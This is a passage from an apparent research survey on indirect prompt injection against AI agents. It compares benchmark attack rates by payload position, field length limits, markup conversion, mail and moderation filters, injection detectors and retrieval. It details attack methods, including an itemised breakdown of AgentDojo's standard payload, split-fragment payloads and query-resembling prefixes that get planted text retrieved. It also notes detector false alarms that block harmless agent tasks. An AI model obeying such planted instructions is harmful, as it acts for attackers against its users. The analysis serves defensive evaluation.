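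INFUSE has the same problem. Its attacker may add text before, after or inside existing content, or replace it. A person who replies to an issue can only add text after it, while the issue's author can usually rewrite the opening text but not the replies. Averaging over all four positions would combine attackers who need only a free account with attackers who need a maintainer's approval. The replacement cases might also remove something the user needs.

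AgentCanary also includes attacks that start from deeper access. The average rate of unsafe outcomes was 42% when the agent's long-term memory already contained malicious rules, and 62% when the agent used a poisoned skill, an add-on that gives it new abilities. These rates are much higher than the 9% for planted external content, but the tasks and payloads also differ. The benchmark starts after the attacker has contaminated the memory or got the user to install the skill, so the figures don't reflect how hard either step is.

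#### Moving an identical payload

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, kept the payload's wording fixed and changed where it appeared. They gave AgentDojo's agents a tool that the attacker controls, and added the payload either to the tool's output or to the description the model reads before choosing a tool. The user's task, the attacker's aim and the test for success stayed the same across 13 models and all four suites.

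The average success rate differed only modestly between tool outputs (37.5%) and tool descriptions (31.5%), but the rates for individual models differed far more. Gemini 3 Flash followed 8.8% of payloads in outputs and 74.6% in descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed 54.9% in outputs and 6.8% in descriptions.

In 35 of the 78 pairs among the thirteen models (44.9%), the model that looked safer against payloads in tool outputs looked less safe against payloads in tool descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would reverse, and the 95% confidence interval of 39.7% to 52.6% includes 50%. For these models and payloads, knowing which of two models better resists attacks in tool outputs gives little or no help in guessing which better resists attacks in tool descriptions.

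This experiment isolates the effect of position more cleanly than the others, but it doesn't compare an outsider with a provider, because the attacker controls the tool in both conditions. An outsider who writes a product review can influence what a legitimate shopping tool returns but can't change the tool's description. A company that connects only its own tools should therefore choose a model mainly by its results on tool outputs, while one that lets employees add tools from a public directory also needs the results on tool descriptions.

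Moving the payload between a tool's description and its output may also change whether the agent reads it, because the agent sees the output only if it calls the tool. GPT-5.4 followed none of the payloads in outputs and between 18.1% and 40.5% of those in descriptions, depending on the suite. The model may be better at ignoring instructions in outputs, or it may have called the attacker's tool less often. Recording how often each model called the tool would help distinguish these explanations.

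How well a defence works can also depend on where the attacker's text is placed. In a smaller test with three models on the banking suite, Sakib and colleagues repeated the user's request after tool calls. Attack success fell from 18.1% to 10.4% when the text was in tool outputs, but rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%, when it was in tool descriptions. A filter that withheld tools from the agent stopped every attack in both positions, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

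#### Adding one more field

Two small StakeBench experiments come closer to showing how much an extra permission helps an attacker. One takes a malicious review written to make the agent cancel an order and pairs it with a rating that either matches or contradicts the text. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded 55.56% of the time with a matching rating and 19.44% with a contradictory one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 86.11% of the time with either rating.

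A real reviewer writes both the text and the rating, so the two wouldn't normally contradict each other. But the experiment approximates a shop where commenters don't control the rating the agent sees. Removing the attacker's control of the rating could considerably reduce their success against an agent that runs on GPT-5. The experiment probably overstates this effect, since a rating that contradicts the text is worse for the attacker than no rating at all.

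In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues changed only a product's picture, adding false promotional claims to the least popular of three packs of cola. Agents then chose that pack 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. When the product also had a low rating, they chose it 23.33% of the time, so the rating reduced the picture's effect but didn't eliminate it. Sellers usually provide the pictures and customers provide the ratings, so a seller who can't influence the ratings is in a weaker position than one who can.

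### Choosing which fields to test

Developers also buy tests from outside firms. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists an indirect prompt injection test by Gray Swan among the third-party evaluations run on the Beam model before its release. To interpret a success rate from a test like that, a customer needs to know how the designers chose which fields would hold the payload.

Suppose a benchmark allows attacks only in fields that any malicious actor could write in and that can hold text of any length. The first condition makes the test more realistic because it rules out a colleague's calendar event or a bill that only one company can issue. It still leaves some room for interpretation, for example on sites that accept reviews only from buyers.

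The length condition does the opposite, because it removes a limit that attackers face in many real fields. This makes no difference on some surfaces, such as email, where an attacker who needs more space than the subject line can use the body. But someone who sends a bank transfer may have only the payment reference. A test confined to fields that hold long text would either leave out bank transfers or give the attacker more space than a bank allows.

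Seip and colleagues also separate who can influence a field from what it can hold, but they do it to protect an agent rather than to test one. They treat any part of a page as user-generated if someone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. That includes the time of a post, because its author decides when to publish it. Their system hides user-generated parts from the agent unless the text fits one of 24 patterns, such as a price or a date, because such a short value can't express an instruction. Values that fit a pattern still stay hidden if neighbouring values could combine into readable text.

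An attack doesn't always need an instruction. In one example from Seip and colleagues, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the package's name in a forum post. An attacker could name a different package, and a check that only tests whether the answer looks like a package name would accept it. The false refund amount in Zhang and colleagues' example works in much the same way. Seip and colleagues therefore have their agent confirm such values with an independent source before acting on them. A benchmark that includes only fields with unlimited space will miss attacks through fields that hold only a price, a quantity or an account number, even where a stranger can fill them in.

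## Length limits, formats and text conversion

A platform can accept a stranger's text and still change it before an agent reads it. A form may limit the number of characters, and the platform may remove markup (the codes that control layout). The agent's connector may return only the first few lines of a message, or convert a web page to plain text. Each of these steps affects whether the payload survives, which is the third of the five conditions.

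Benchmarks mostly leave out length limits, format restrictions and text conversion. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that limiting the length or format of AgentDojo's payloads would make its attacker more realistic.

### How much a field can hold

The table compares nine fields with a payload of 347 characters, the length of one version of AgentDojo's standard attack. Except for the SEPA figure, these are long-standing limits that platforms can change, so anyone relying on one should check it first.

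| Field | Maximum length | Room for 347 characters? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference on a UK Faster Payment | 18 characters | No |
| Last name in a Salesforce enquiry form | 80 characters | No |
| Reference on a SEPA (euro) transfer | 140 characters | No |
| Subject of an Outlook meeting | 255 characters | No |
| Title of a GitHub issue | 256 characters | No |
| Page address requested from an Apache web server | About 8,000 bytes by default | Yes |
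| Description in a Salesforce enquiry form | 32,000 characters | Yes |
| Body of a GitHub issue | 65,536 characters | Yes |
| Product review | Varies by shop, often thousands of characters | Usually |

Most of the short fields come with a long one that the same person fills in, as an email's subject comes with a body. A short limit then protects the agent only if its connector returns the short field alone, as when it lists only meeting titles. Bank transfers are often an exception because they have no second field.

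### AgentDojo's standard payload in a bank transfer

SEPA, the Single Euro Payments Area, lets people send euros across most of Europe under common rules. EACT, an association of corporate treasurers, publishes a standard for filling in the payment reference, which it describes as a 140-character field. EACT says the European Payments Council, which writes the scheme's rules, approved the standard. The rules also include an annex on "Extended Remittance Information", according to the Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Customer-to-PSP IGs 2025 Version 1.0* (2025), so some payments can presumably carry more text.

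The standard payload in AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, poses as an important message from the user. The benchmark's version for Inspect, the British government's testing software, uses this attack by default. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prints an example that tries to make the agent send someone a link. The example is 347 characters long, including spaces, which is about two and a half times what the payment reference holds.

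| Part of the payload | Characters |
|---|---|
| Labels marking the start and end | 27 |
| Claim to be the user, addressed to the model by name | 69 |
| Request to do something before the user's task | 94 |
| The attacker's goal | 48 |
| Permission to return to the user's task afterwards | 75 |
| Thanks and signature | 27 |
| Spaces between the parts | 7 |
| Total | 347 |

The goal leaves 92 characters for everything else. The request to act before doing the user's task is 94 characters long, so it wouldn't fit even with all the other parts dropped. The claim to be the user would fit but leave only 22 characters. A payer would have to drop both the request to act first and the permission to return to the task, or find much shorter ways to say them.

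Leaving out the names of the user and the model would save 32 characters, but the payload would still have 315. The omission might lower the attack's success rate only slightly, since correct names raised it by only about two percentage points in the AgentDojo experiments. Some goals also take more space than this one. An attacker who wants money has to include an international bank account number, which can have up to 34 characters.

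The limit on permitted characters restricts an attacker less than the length limit does. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) requires every payment provider to support unaccented letters, digits, spaces and ten punctuation marks, and providers can agree to support more. The payload contains only five characters outside this basic set (four angle brackets and an exclamation mark), and a reader would understand it without them. The rule matters more if the attacker wants the agent to send something to an email address, because the set doesn't include the @ sign.

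#### Do shorter payloads work?

Liang and colleagues also tested three shorter AgentDojo payloads, each of which would fit in 140 characters if it carried the same goal. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3.1 without any defence and the length of each printed example.

| Payload | Characters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, labelled as a to-do item | 54 | 2.32% |
| The goal, formatted as a system message | 68 | 2.63% |
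| The goal, with a demand to ignore earlier instructions | 94 | 1.69% |
| Important message in the user's name | 347 | 41.31% |

The long payload succeeded more than fifteen times as often as the best short one. If tries were independent, an attacker would need 6 tries with the long payload for a 95% chance of at least one success, and 113 with the best short one. An attacker paying by bank transfer would have to attach a traceable name to each try.

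But the payloads differ in wording as well as length. Only the long one includes a claim that it comes from the user, which might account for much of its success. That claim and the goal together take 118 characters, so a payload with both could fit in a payment reference, but these results don't show how well it would work. Three crude short payloads also show little about what a skilled writer could do with 140 characters.

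### Text that a tool cuts off

If text is too long for a form, the sender finds out and can shorten it, but the sender usually doesn't find out when a tool cuts the text later.

Suppose a mail tool returns the first 200 characters of each message. In the example from Liang and colleagues, the goal starts at character 180, so the preview would end partway through the link. The agent would read that it should do something before the user's task, but it wouldn't have the full link it was supposed to send. If the agent then opened the whole message, the cut would make no difference. Previews therefore protect an agent best during a task it can finish without opening any messages, such as counting the day's enquiries.

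A tool can also extract only the part of a field it needs. Companies often ask customers to put an invoice number in the payment reference, and accounting software can match that number to a bill. If the software passes only the invoice number to the agent, the rest of the reference never reaches it. An assistant that explains a customer's bank statement is more likely to receive the full text, because the customer may want to know what the payer wrote.

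### Removing markup

Websites commonly remove certain code from what users submit, mainly to stop attackers from running programs in other visitors' browsers. These filters leave ordinary sentences unchanged. They might delete the labels at the start and end of AgentDojo's payload because they look like HTML, the markup language of web pages, but the other 320 characters would still make sense.

A service may also clean up text only for human readers. GitHub hides HTML comments when it displays an issue in a browser, but its API by default returns the source the author typed, including those comments. An agent that reads issues through the API can therefore receive text that the maintainer doesn't see on the page.

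Browsers replace the spaces in a web address with codes, and a server log may keep those codes. This makes the text longer and harder for a person to read, but a language model can probably still understand it.

### Converting a web page

A web page contains much more than the words a visitor sees, and developers can pass it to a model in several ways. They can extract the plain text, pass on the HTML, or keep the server's whole response, including its headers (technical information that a browser receives but doesn't display). They can also load the page in a browser and take a snapshot, a structured description of the resulting page. The table shows what typically happens to text in different places, though converters vary.

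| Where the text is | Plain text | HTML | Whole response | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible paragraph or review | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Page element that visitors can't see | Usually kept | Kept | Kept | Depends on the element |
| Comment in the HTML | Usually dropped | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Response header | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested whether a page's format affects what the model does. They took 100 different payloads from their survey of the public web, each with a page that contained it. They gave each page to 13 models in all four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. They then read each answer to see whether the model had followed the payload instead of summarising the page.

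| Format | Followed the payload | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Whole response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Given plain text, small models followed 8.0% of the payloads, and medium, large and closed-source models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the effect of the format to clues in the markup. HTML can show that a sentence is in an element invisible to visitors. Once a converter removes the markup, the same sentence looks like an ordinary part of the page.

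HTML and whole responses were often too long for a model's context, and the resulting errors complicate the comparison with plain text. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a low rate in these formats doesn't show that the model resisted. The errors probably don't explain the whole difference, though. Even if the failed runs had followed the payload 8% of the time, the rate would have been only about 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for whole responses, still below the 3.9% for plain text.

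The plain-text rate may also understate how often models follow a payload that survives conversion. Many payloads in the survey were in headers or comments, which plain text normally leaves out. If the sample of 100 included some of these, the models never saw those payloads in plain text, but the 3.9% rate still includes them. Plain text would then protect the agent from some payloads and make it more likely to follow the rest.

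Closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it.

These rates don't apply directly to agents with tools. The models only had to write a summary, and the payloads came from real sites whose owners often wanted to disrupt automated visitors or keep their content from being copied. A payload written and tested to make a particular agent send an email might succeed much more often.

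Keeping the markup may also help less against outsiders who post on other people's sites. Most of the payloads in the survey were invisible to visitors. A site's owner can easily hide text this way, but a reviewer usually can't, because the shop decides how reviews appear. HTML might still show the model that a sentence belongs to a review, but it wouldn't show any attempt to hide it.

A converter could load the page, discard whatever a visitor wouldn't see, and extract the text. This would keep the input short and remove many of the site owner's hidden payloads, but not instructions in visible reviews or forum posts, where a stranger is most likely to be able to write.

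### Splitting a payload

An attacker whose text doesn't fit in one field might try to split it across several. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents will put together an instruction from incomplete pieces. The paper is mainly about whether an attacker can avoid stating the whole goal in one place, but its results are also relevant to short fields.

Each attack split an instruction across two fragments and used a cue to get the agent to combine them. The cue did not name the goal. The researchers placed the fragments in long filler text and added the cue after it. A language model then revised the fragments and the cue based on the agent's behavior, a process that could run the agent up to 129 times per attack. An outsider would need access to a similar agent to do the same.

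The researchers tested seven models in simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments, with 81 combinations of task and goal per model. With 8,000 tokens of filler (roughly 6,000 English words), the split attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average. A complete instruction without filler, improved by the same kind of search, succeeded 32.8% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested all four combinations of splitting and filler on the four models where the split attack had gained the most, to separate the two effects.

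| Payload | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Two fragments and a cue | 0% | 75.3% |

So splitting worked only when the attacker added far more text than a complete instruction needs. At about four characters per token, the filler alone is about 32,000 characters, enough to fill about 230 SEPA payment references. That much text fits in an email or the body of a GitHub issue, where a complete payload would fit without being split.

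The attack also worked with the fragments in separate tool outputs, succeeding 40.7% of the time with 8,000 tokens of filler in total and 47.6% with 16,000. The researchers divided the filler among the outputs, repeated each fragment three times, and added a short introduction that encouraged the agent to remember related information. Each output still contained far more text than a payment reference could hold.

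On this evidence, splitting a payload doesn't remove the length barrier, but it might still help in two cases that the experiment didn't cover. An agent that reads a year of bank transactions has plenty of other text in its context, which might serve the same purpose as the filler without the attacker having to write it. An attacker who doesn't care about concealing the goal could also continue one message across three transfers. Lee and colleagues required every fragment to be incomplete and supplied the filler themselves, so their results don't settle how well either approach would work.

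Whatever the method, the agent has to retrieve all the essential pieces. If it had an independent 50% chance of fetching each of three references, it would see all three only 12.5% of the time. In practice, an assistant that lists the latest transactions would probably fetch three consecutive transfers together, while one that searches for a particular invoice might fetch only one or none.

Models also differed greatly in whether they combined fragments from separate outputs. With 16,000 tokens of filler, the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time on Ministral-3-14B, 3.7% on Qwen-3.6-27B, and never on GPT-5.6-Luna. Qwen followed 72.8% of the attacks when the fragments were in the same piece of content, so a model that combines fragments within one document may rarely do so across several.

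Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of filler when the fragments were together. Average success was 54.1% with 2,000 tokens, 61.4% with 8,000 and 60.8% with 16,000. These results show how much surrounding text helps a split attack. To measure how short a complete payload can be, researchers would instead have to keep the model, goal and field the same and search for the best payload at each of several length limits, such as 18, 140 and 256 characters.

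## Spam filters and moderation as accidental barriers

A payload that fits its field must still get past the platform's filters. Most of these filters exist to stop fraud, advertising and vandalism, so they catch an injection only when it resembles one of those. Injection detectors look for the planted instructions themselves. They often sit between an agent's tools and its model, and they can stop the agent's ordinary work by flagging harmless text.

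### What mail filters check

Mail providers check where a message comes from. Under DKIM, a common method of sender authentication, the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature that the recipient's server verifies. A valid signature shows that the domain authorised the message, but not that its owner is honest. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), from a company that sells email security, describes more than a million retail-themed phishing emails that attackers sent from compromised websites or lookalike domains, with DKIM set up.

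Providers also estimate how likely a message is to be spam or phishing. Microsoft (2026) lists some of the signals its service uses: the reputation of the sender, domain, network address and links; signs of brand imitation; and the output of models that classify spam and phishing.

Suppose a stranger with an account at a large mail provider emails a company to ask whether it can deliver forty chairs by Friday, and adds an instruction for the company's AI assistant. The domain has a good reputation and the signature is valid. The email has no link or attachment for a filter to check, and mentions no brand to compare it with. Only the instruction is unusual, and a spam filter's training data may contain few like it. TechRepublic's *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* also describes traditional filters as unlikely to notice hidden instructions.

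An email can contain two versions of its text, one plain and one in HTML. Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told TechRepublic that in some recent attacks the two were completely different. If the filter checks one version and the assistant's connector returns the other, the agent reads text that the filter never checked.

Filters have more evidence to act on if the attacker needs many tries. A thousand similar emails from a new address look like bulk mail whatever they contain, and complaints from recipients damage the sender's reputation. A spam filter may therefore be better at limiting repeated attempts than at stopping the first email.

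Microsoft researchers searched emails for a rare set of invisible characters in order to find hidden prompt injections. Matches jumped from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, but the messages they sampled contained no instructions for an AI. They came from a bulk campaign offering business loans, and the senders had put the characters inside words such as "funding" to keep filters from recognising those words. Microsoft's other checks, including reputation and authentication, still flagged over 99% of the messages, although the senders used a reputable marketing service. The emails came from about 150 finance-themed domains, and most contained tracked links. The enquiry about chairs has neither feature, so the 99% figure is of little use in predicting whether a filter would stop it.

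### The email Barracuda described

On 7 October 2026, Barracuda published research on a phishing email that carried a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email came from a public-sector domain, listed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and had a trusted spam confidence score. The lure was a password-protected attachment, which ordinary security software has trouble inspecting. If the recipient ignored the attachment, the hidden instructions could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent.

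*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes another of Barracuda's examples, in which hidden text instructed an assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority task in its summary. An employee who trusted the summary might then pay the attacker.

The phishing email in Barracuda's sample may have received its trusted score because it skipped spam filtering. Microsoft's mail system gives its most trusted "spam confidence level" to messages that skip filtering, for example because an administrator has put the sender on an allow list. If the sample's score was of this kind, the filter never assessed the email's content.

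The sender may not have been an outsider either. The attacker could have forged the address or taken over a real mailbox. Sender authentication is meant to catch forged addresses, so a forgery would suggest that the domain or the recipient had weak settings. If the attacker took over a mailbox, the email isn't evidence of what a stranger could send.

Barracuda's account is also a vendor's description of a single sample. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and neither news report mentions an assistant that followed the instructions. Barracuda does publish counts of other threats. MSP Channel's *Barracuda Networks highlights rising email threats in 2026 report* describes the company's analysis of 3.1 billion emails from January 2026, one in three of which were malicious or unwanted.

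Other reports suggest that attackers are still experimenting. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes a phishing email that may have contained hidden instructions for automated security software. According to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, the email security company Sublime Security saw, in one week, a few dozen cases of phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text, such as a newsletter or a romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that an AI-based filter would rate the email as harmless, but Sublime hadn't seen this work. In *Cómo pueden los ataques de inyección de prompts por correo electrónico* (May 2026), the security company Darktrace wrote that prompt injection had so far affected only a handful of confirmed victims.

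### Measuring delivery

In a test by the security company Forcepoint, a payload hidden in an email made the summary give different dates and an invoice amount more than five times the real one. But Forcepoint gave the email directly to an isolated summariser without safeguards, so the payload never had to pass a mail provider's filter.

The figures from Barracuda, Microsoft and Forcepoint don't measure how likely a provider is to deliver an injected email. To estimate this, researchers would have to send payloads from new and established accounts to test mailboxes at several providers, then record whether the provider rejected each email, sent it to junk or delivered it to the inbox. They would also need to send the same emails without the payload, because otherwise they might blame the payload for a failure caused by the new account's lack of reputation.

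### Posts, reviews and wiki edits

Forum filters commonly look for links, repeated text, abusive language and new accounts, and users can report what the filters miss. Shops look for signs of fake reviews, such as a sudden run of five-star ratings or several accounts on one device. On Wikipedia, automated programs undo edits that resemble earlier vandalism, and volunteers check recent changes.

A short, polite comment from an established account may not trigger any of these automated checks. A human moderator is more likely to notice a sentence that tells an AI assistant what to do, and can remove it as off topic. But moderators have less reason to question a false statement that looks like ordinary content, such as the wrong package name in Seip and colleagues' example.

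To measure moderation, researchers would have to post payloads from accounts of different ages and record how many appeared and how long each stayed up. On a live site, other people's agents might also read the payloads, so the researchers would need to use harmless ones or a section of the site closed to the public. Without these measurements, a site's moderation rules aren't enough to estimate the probability that a payload will be accepted.

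### Detectors built to find instructions

An injection detector is usually a small language model trained to score text by how much it resembles an attack. Some detectors also use hand-written rules. Darktrace looks for an unusual concentration of prompt-like phrases in an email, because broad rules raise many false alarms and narrow ones miss attacks. Even a precise-looking rule can raise false alarms, as when Microsoft's first search for invisible characters also flagged emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters.

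Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often 15 detectors interfere with an agent's normal work. He ran the tool calls that solve each AgentDojo task, without any attack, and gave the 339 outputs to the detectors. He did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Every output was harmless, so every flag was a false alarm. He counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs, because the agent would then lose that output or have to stop and ask a person.

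In one of these tasks, the user asks an assistant to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation, and the detector PIGuard gives this text the highest possible injection score. An agent that drops flagged outputs would fail the task even though nobody had attacked it.

The table shows seven of the detectors. The figures for false alarms and blocked tasks are for AgentDojo, with each detector at its default setting. To compare how many attacks the detectors caught, Liu adjusted each one until it flagged 1% of harmless outputs. For the attacks on τ-bench, he put the payload in a product's name, which a marketplace seller would normally write.

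| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
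| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% |

The percentage of tasks blocked is higher than the percentage of outputs flagged because each task needs several tool outputs, about 3.5 on average in AgentDojo. If ProtectAI v2's false alarms were independent, its 30.1% rate would block about 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. By the same calculation, even a 1% rate would block about 18% of tasks that need 20 tool calls.

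False alarms also greatly outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If one tool output in 10,000 contained an injection (an invented figure), a detector that catches 82.2% of injections and flags 1% of harmless outputs would raise about 120 false alarms for every attack it caught. Reviewers may then start approving flagged outputs without looking at them.

Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In tests that mixed harmless and injected AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard at its default setting caught just under three-quarters of the attacks and flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the attacks. Horizon-Labs did far better under the same limit, so catching attacks doesn't always require a high rate of false alarms.

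Liu attributes much of this difference to the kind of text in each detector's training data. PIGuard was trained on complete examples from BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, and caught 95.1% of the attacks there. Its training data also included most of the payloads he used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. In tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of the payloads that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't. Horizon-Labs was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

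Testing a detector on ordinary prose can mislead a company choosing one for an agent. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of harmless business emails but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs. The company would learn more by running the detector on its own agent's outputs. Even then, testing on public attacks would give only an upper bound on how many injections the detector will catch, because a real attacker can adapt the payload to it.

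#### Harmless text about security

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on harmless text that resembles an attack. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on the usual test. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The same detector flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public collections.

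They then tried every sensitivity setting on the three detectors they had trained, and none combined an F1 score of at least 0.95 with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on those prompts. Training on additional harmless lookalikes nearly eliminated false alarms on the examples written for the benchmark, but most of the false alarms on the prompts from public collections remained.

Shire and Kim chose this material to provoke false alarms, so an ordinary mailbox should produce far fewer. But an agent that handles vulnerability reports for a software project would see such text every day. Someone who reports a prompt injection may quote the payload, and a detector that blocks the report would keep the agent from helping with the problem.

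### Whether the agent reads a post before its removal

Moderators who approve posts before publication can keep a payload from reaching an agent. If they remove posts only after publication, an agent that visits before the removal can still read the payload.

Suppose a forum removes a malicious post after T hours and an agent checks the forum every h hours. If the post appears at a random time, the chance that the agent reads it before the forum removes it is T/h, up to a maximum of 1. With removal after two hours and a daily check, that is about 8%. But an attacker who knows when the agent prepares its daily summary can post just before then and raise the chance to nearly 100%. Removal also does little to protect an agent that starts work whenever someone opens a ticket, because the agent may read the text within seconds.

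For an agent that looks up old pages, the share of payloads that moderators eventually remove matters more than how quickly they remove them. If a forum's moderators remove 90% of payloads within a day, an agent that searches the forum a month later can encounter only the remaining 10%.

Copies of the payload may also remain after a moderator deletes the original. Many sites email new comments to subscribers, and deleting a comment doesn't remove those emails. A company's knowledge base may keep a deleted review until its next update. The agent can then read the payload from a copy, even if it never visited the original page.

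### Whether the agent reads the spam folder

A mail provider can reject a suspicious message, hold it in quarantine, or deliver it to the spam folder. Rejection keeps the message out of the mailbox, and quarantine normally does too. A message in the spam folder is still in the mailbox, so an agent may be able to read it.

Whether a spam filter keeps an attacker's email from an agent depends largely on the connector's developer. Gmail's API has long left spam out of message searches unless the developer asks for it. Microsoft's general request for a user's messages covers more than the inbox, so a developer who wants only the inbox has to specify that folder.

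A user's request can also expose an agent to messages that the spam filter caught. Someone expecting a job offer may ask an assistant to check whether it went to spam, and the assistant then has to read the messages the filter rated most suspicious. If a filter sends 80% of injected emails to spam, an agent that reads only the inbox can encounter the remaining 20%, but one that also searches the spam folder can encounter all of them.

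## Experiments on whether planted text is retrieved

A payload can pass every filter and still sit in a mailbox for years without any agent reading it. An assistant with access to 50,000 emails can't fit them all into its context, so it fetches a few for each task. Most benchmarks ensure that the payload is among those few, but some experiments test whether it is retrieved when other text could be selected instead.

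### Similarity search and the top K

Many agents search by meaning. An embedding model turns each stored text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The system turns each question into a vector too, scores the stored texts by their similarity to the question, and adds the top K to the context, where K is a number the developer chooses.

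The usual score is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Write q for the question's vector, p for the planted item's, and D for the vectors of the legitimate items. The planted item enters the context if fewer than K legitimate items score higher:

|{d in D : sim(q, d) > sim(q, p)}| < K

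Suppose an employee asks how to claim travel expenses, K is 5, and the five best legitimate documents have invented scores of 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.66. A planted item that scores 0.69 takes fifth place and pushes out the document at 0.66. If it scored 0.64, it would come sixth and the agent wouldn't see it. The attacker has to beat the fifth-best legitimate score, usually without knowing what it is. If the company then adds a new expenses guide that scores 0.72, the score to beat rises to 0.71 and the planted item at 0.69 drops out.

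This score depends only on the text, so an outsider's email is scored the same way as the finance department's own guide unless the developer adds a rule that favours trusted sources.

### Shortcuts in earlier research

Early studies of indirect prompt injection rarely tested whether the planted text would be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers avoided this step. Some put the payload in the newest email and had the user ask about the newest email. Some built a collection containing only the payload. Others had the user type special words that the search was sure to match.

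Researchers studying poisoned retrieval tried to get planted text into the results, usually to make a chatbot give a wrong answer. Some of their attacks required the embedding model's internal parameters, which an outsider doesn't have for a commercial model such as OpenAI's. A common method that works without them is to put the expected question in front of the planted text. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes PoisonedRAG, another of these attacks, as optimising planted text both to be retrieved and to produce the answer the attacker wants.

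An earlier study of a worm that spreads between email assistants came closer to a full test of injection. Its malicious emails included general descriptions of companies to help the emails turn up in searches. In the setting Chang and colleagues used, this method had a retrieval rate of effectively zero.

### One planted item in eleven collections

Chang and colleagues tested an attacker who could add one item to a collection but couldn't read the rest, and who could send text to the embedding model but couldn't see its parameters. A stranger who emails a company would have much the same access if the company used an embedding model that anyone can pay to use. But the attacker in the experiments also knew the user's question in advance, which a stranger usually doesn't.

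The eleven collections came from BEIR, a standard set of tests for search software. They ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, on subjects including medicine, finance and fact-checking. The researchers took 100 questions from each collection, planted one item per question, and checked whether it reached the top five results. They compared the payload alone, the payload after a copy of the question, and the payload after a short prefix chosen to resemble the question.

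The payload alone never reached the top five in any of the eleven collections. With a prefix of 5 to 10 tokens (words or parts of words), the planted item reached the top five nearly every time in seven of them. On two harder collections, MS MARCO and ArguAna, a prefix of about 15 tokens typically raised the rate above 80%. Copying the question was less effective, with a rate of only about 20% on ArguAna.

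The zero result is good evidence that bare commands fail to be retrieved, but it doesn't show that all ordinary writing would fail too. The payload was an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything and mentioned none of the subjects in the collections, so it had little chance of resembling a question about them. An email about travel expenses would be much closer to a question about travel expenses, even without a prefix.

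The researchers compared the eleven collections using one embedding model, and compared the eight embedding models on a single collection of financial questions, so they left most combinations untested. The prefix worked well on all eight models, including large commercial ones, so a company probably can't solve the problem by buying a better embedding model.

#### Competition from relevant documents

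The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack, which worked about as well on 5.4 million documents as on 36,000. Its success depended on how closely the legitimate documents matched the question.

Chang and colleagues measured this competition by the score of the fifth-ranked legitimate document, which was 0.66 in the expenses example. This score averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 where the attack failed.

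A question that several company documents already answer well is therefore harder to attack than one nobody has written about. If only one old memo mentions how to claim for a lost laptop, the other four documents in the top five barely match the question, and a planted item can easily outrank them. Writing more good documentation would help, but only on subjects the company expects questions about.

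#### Knowing the embedding model

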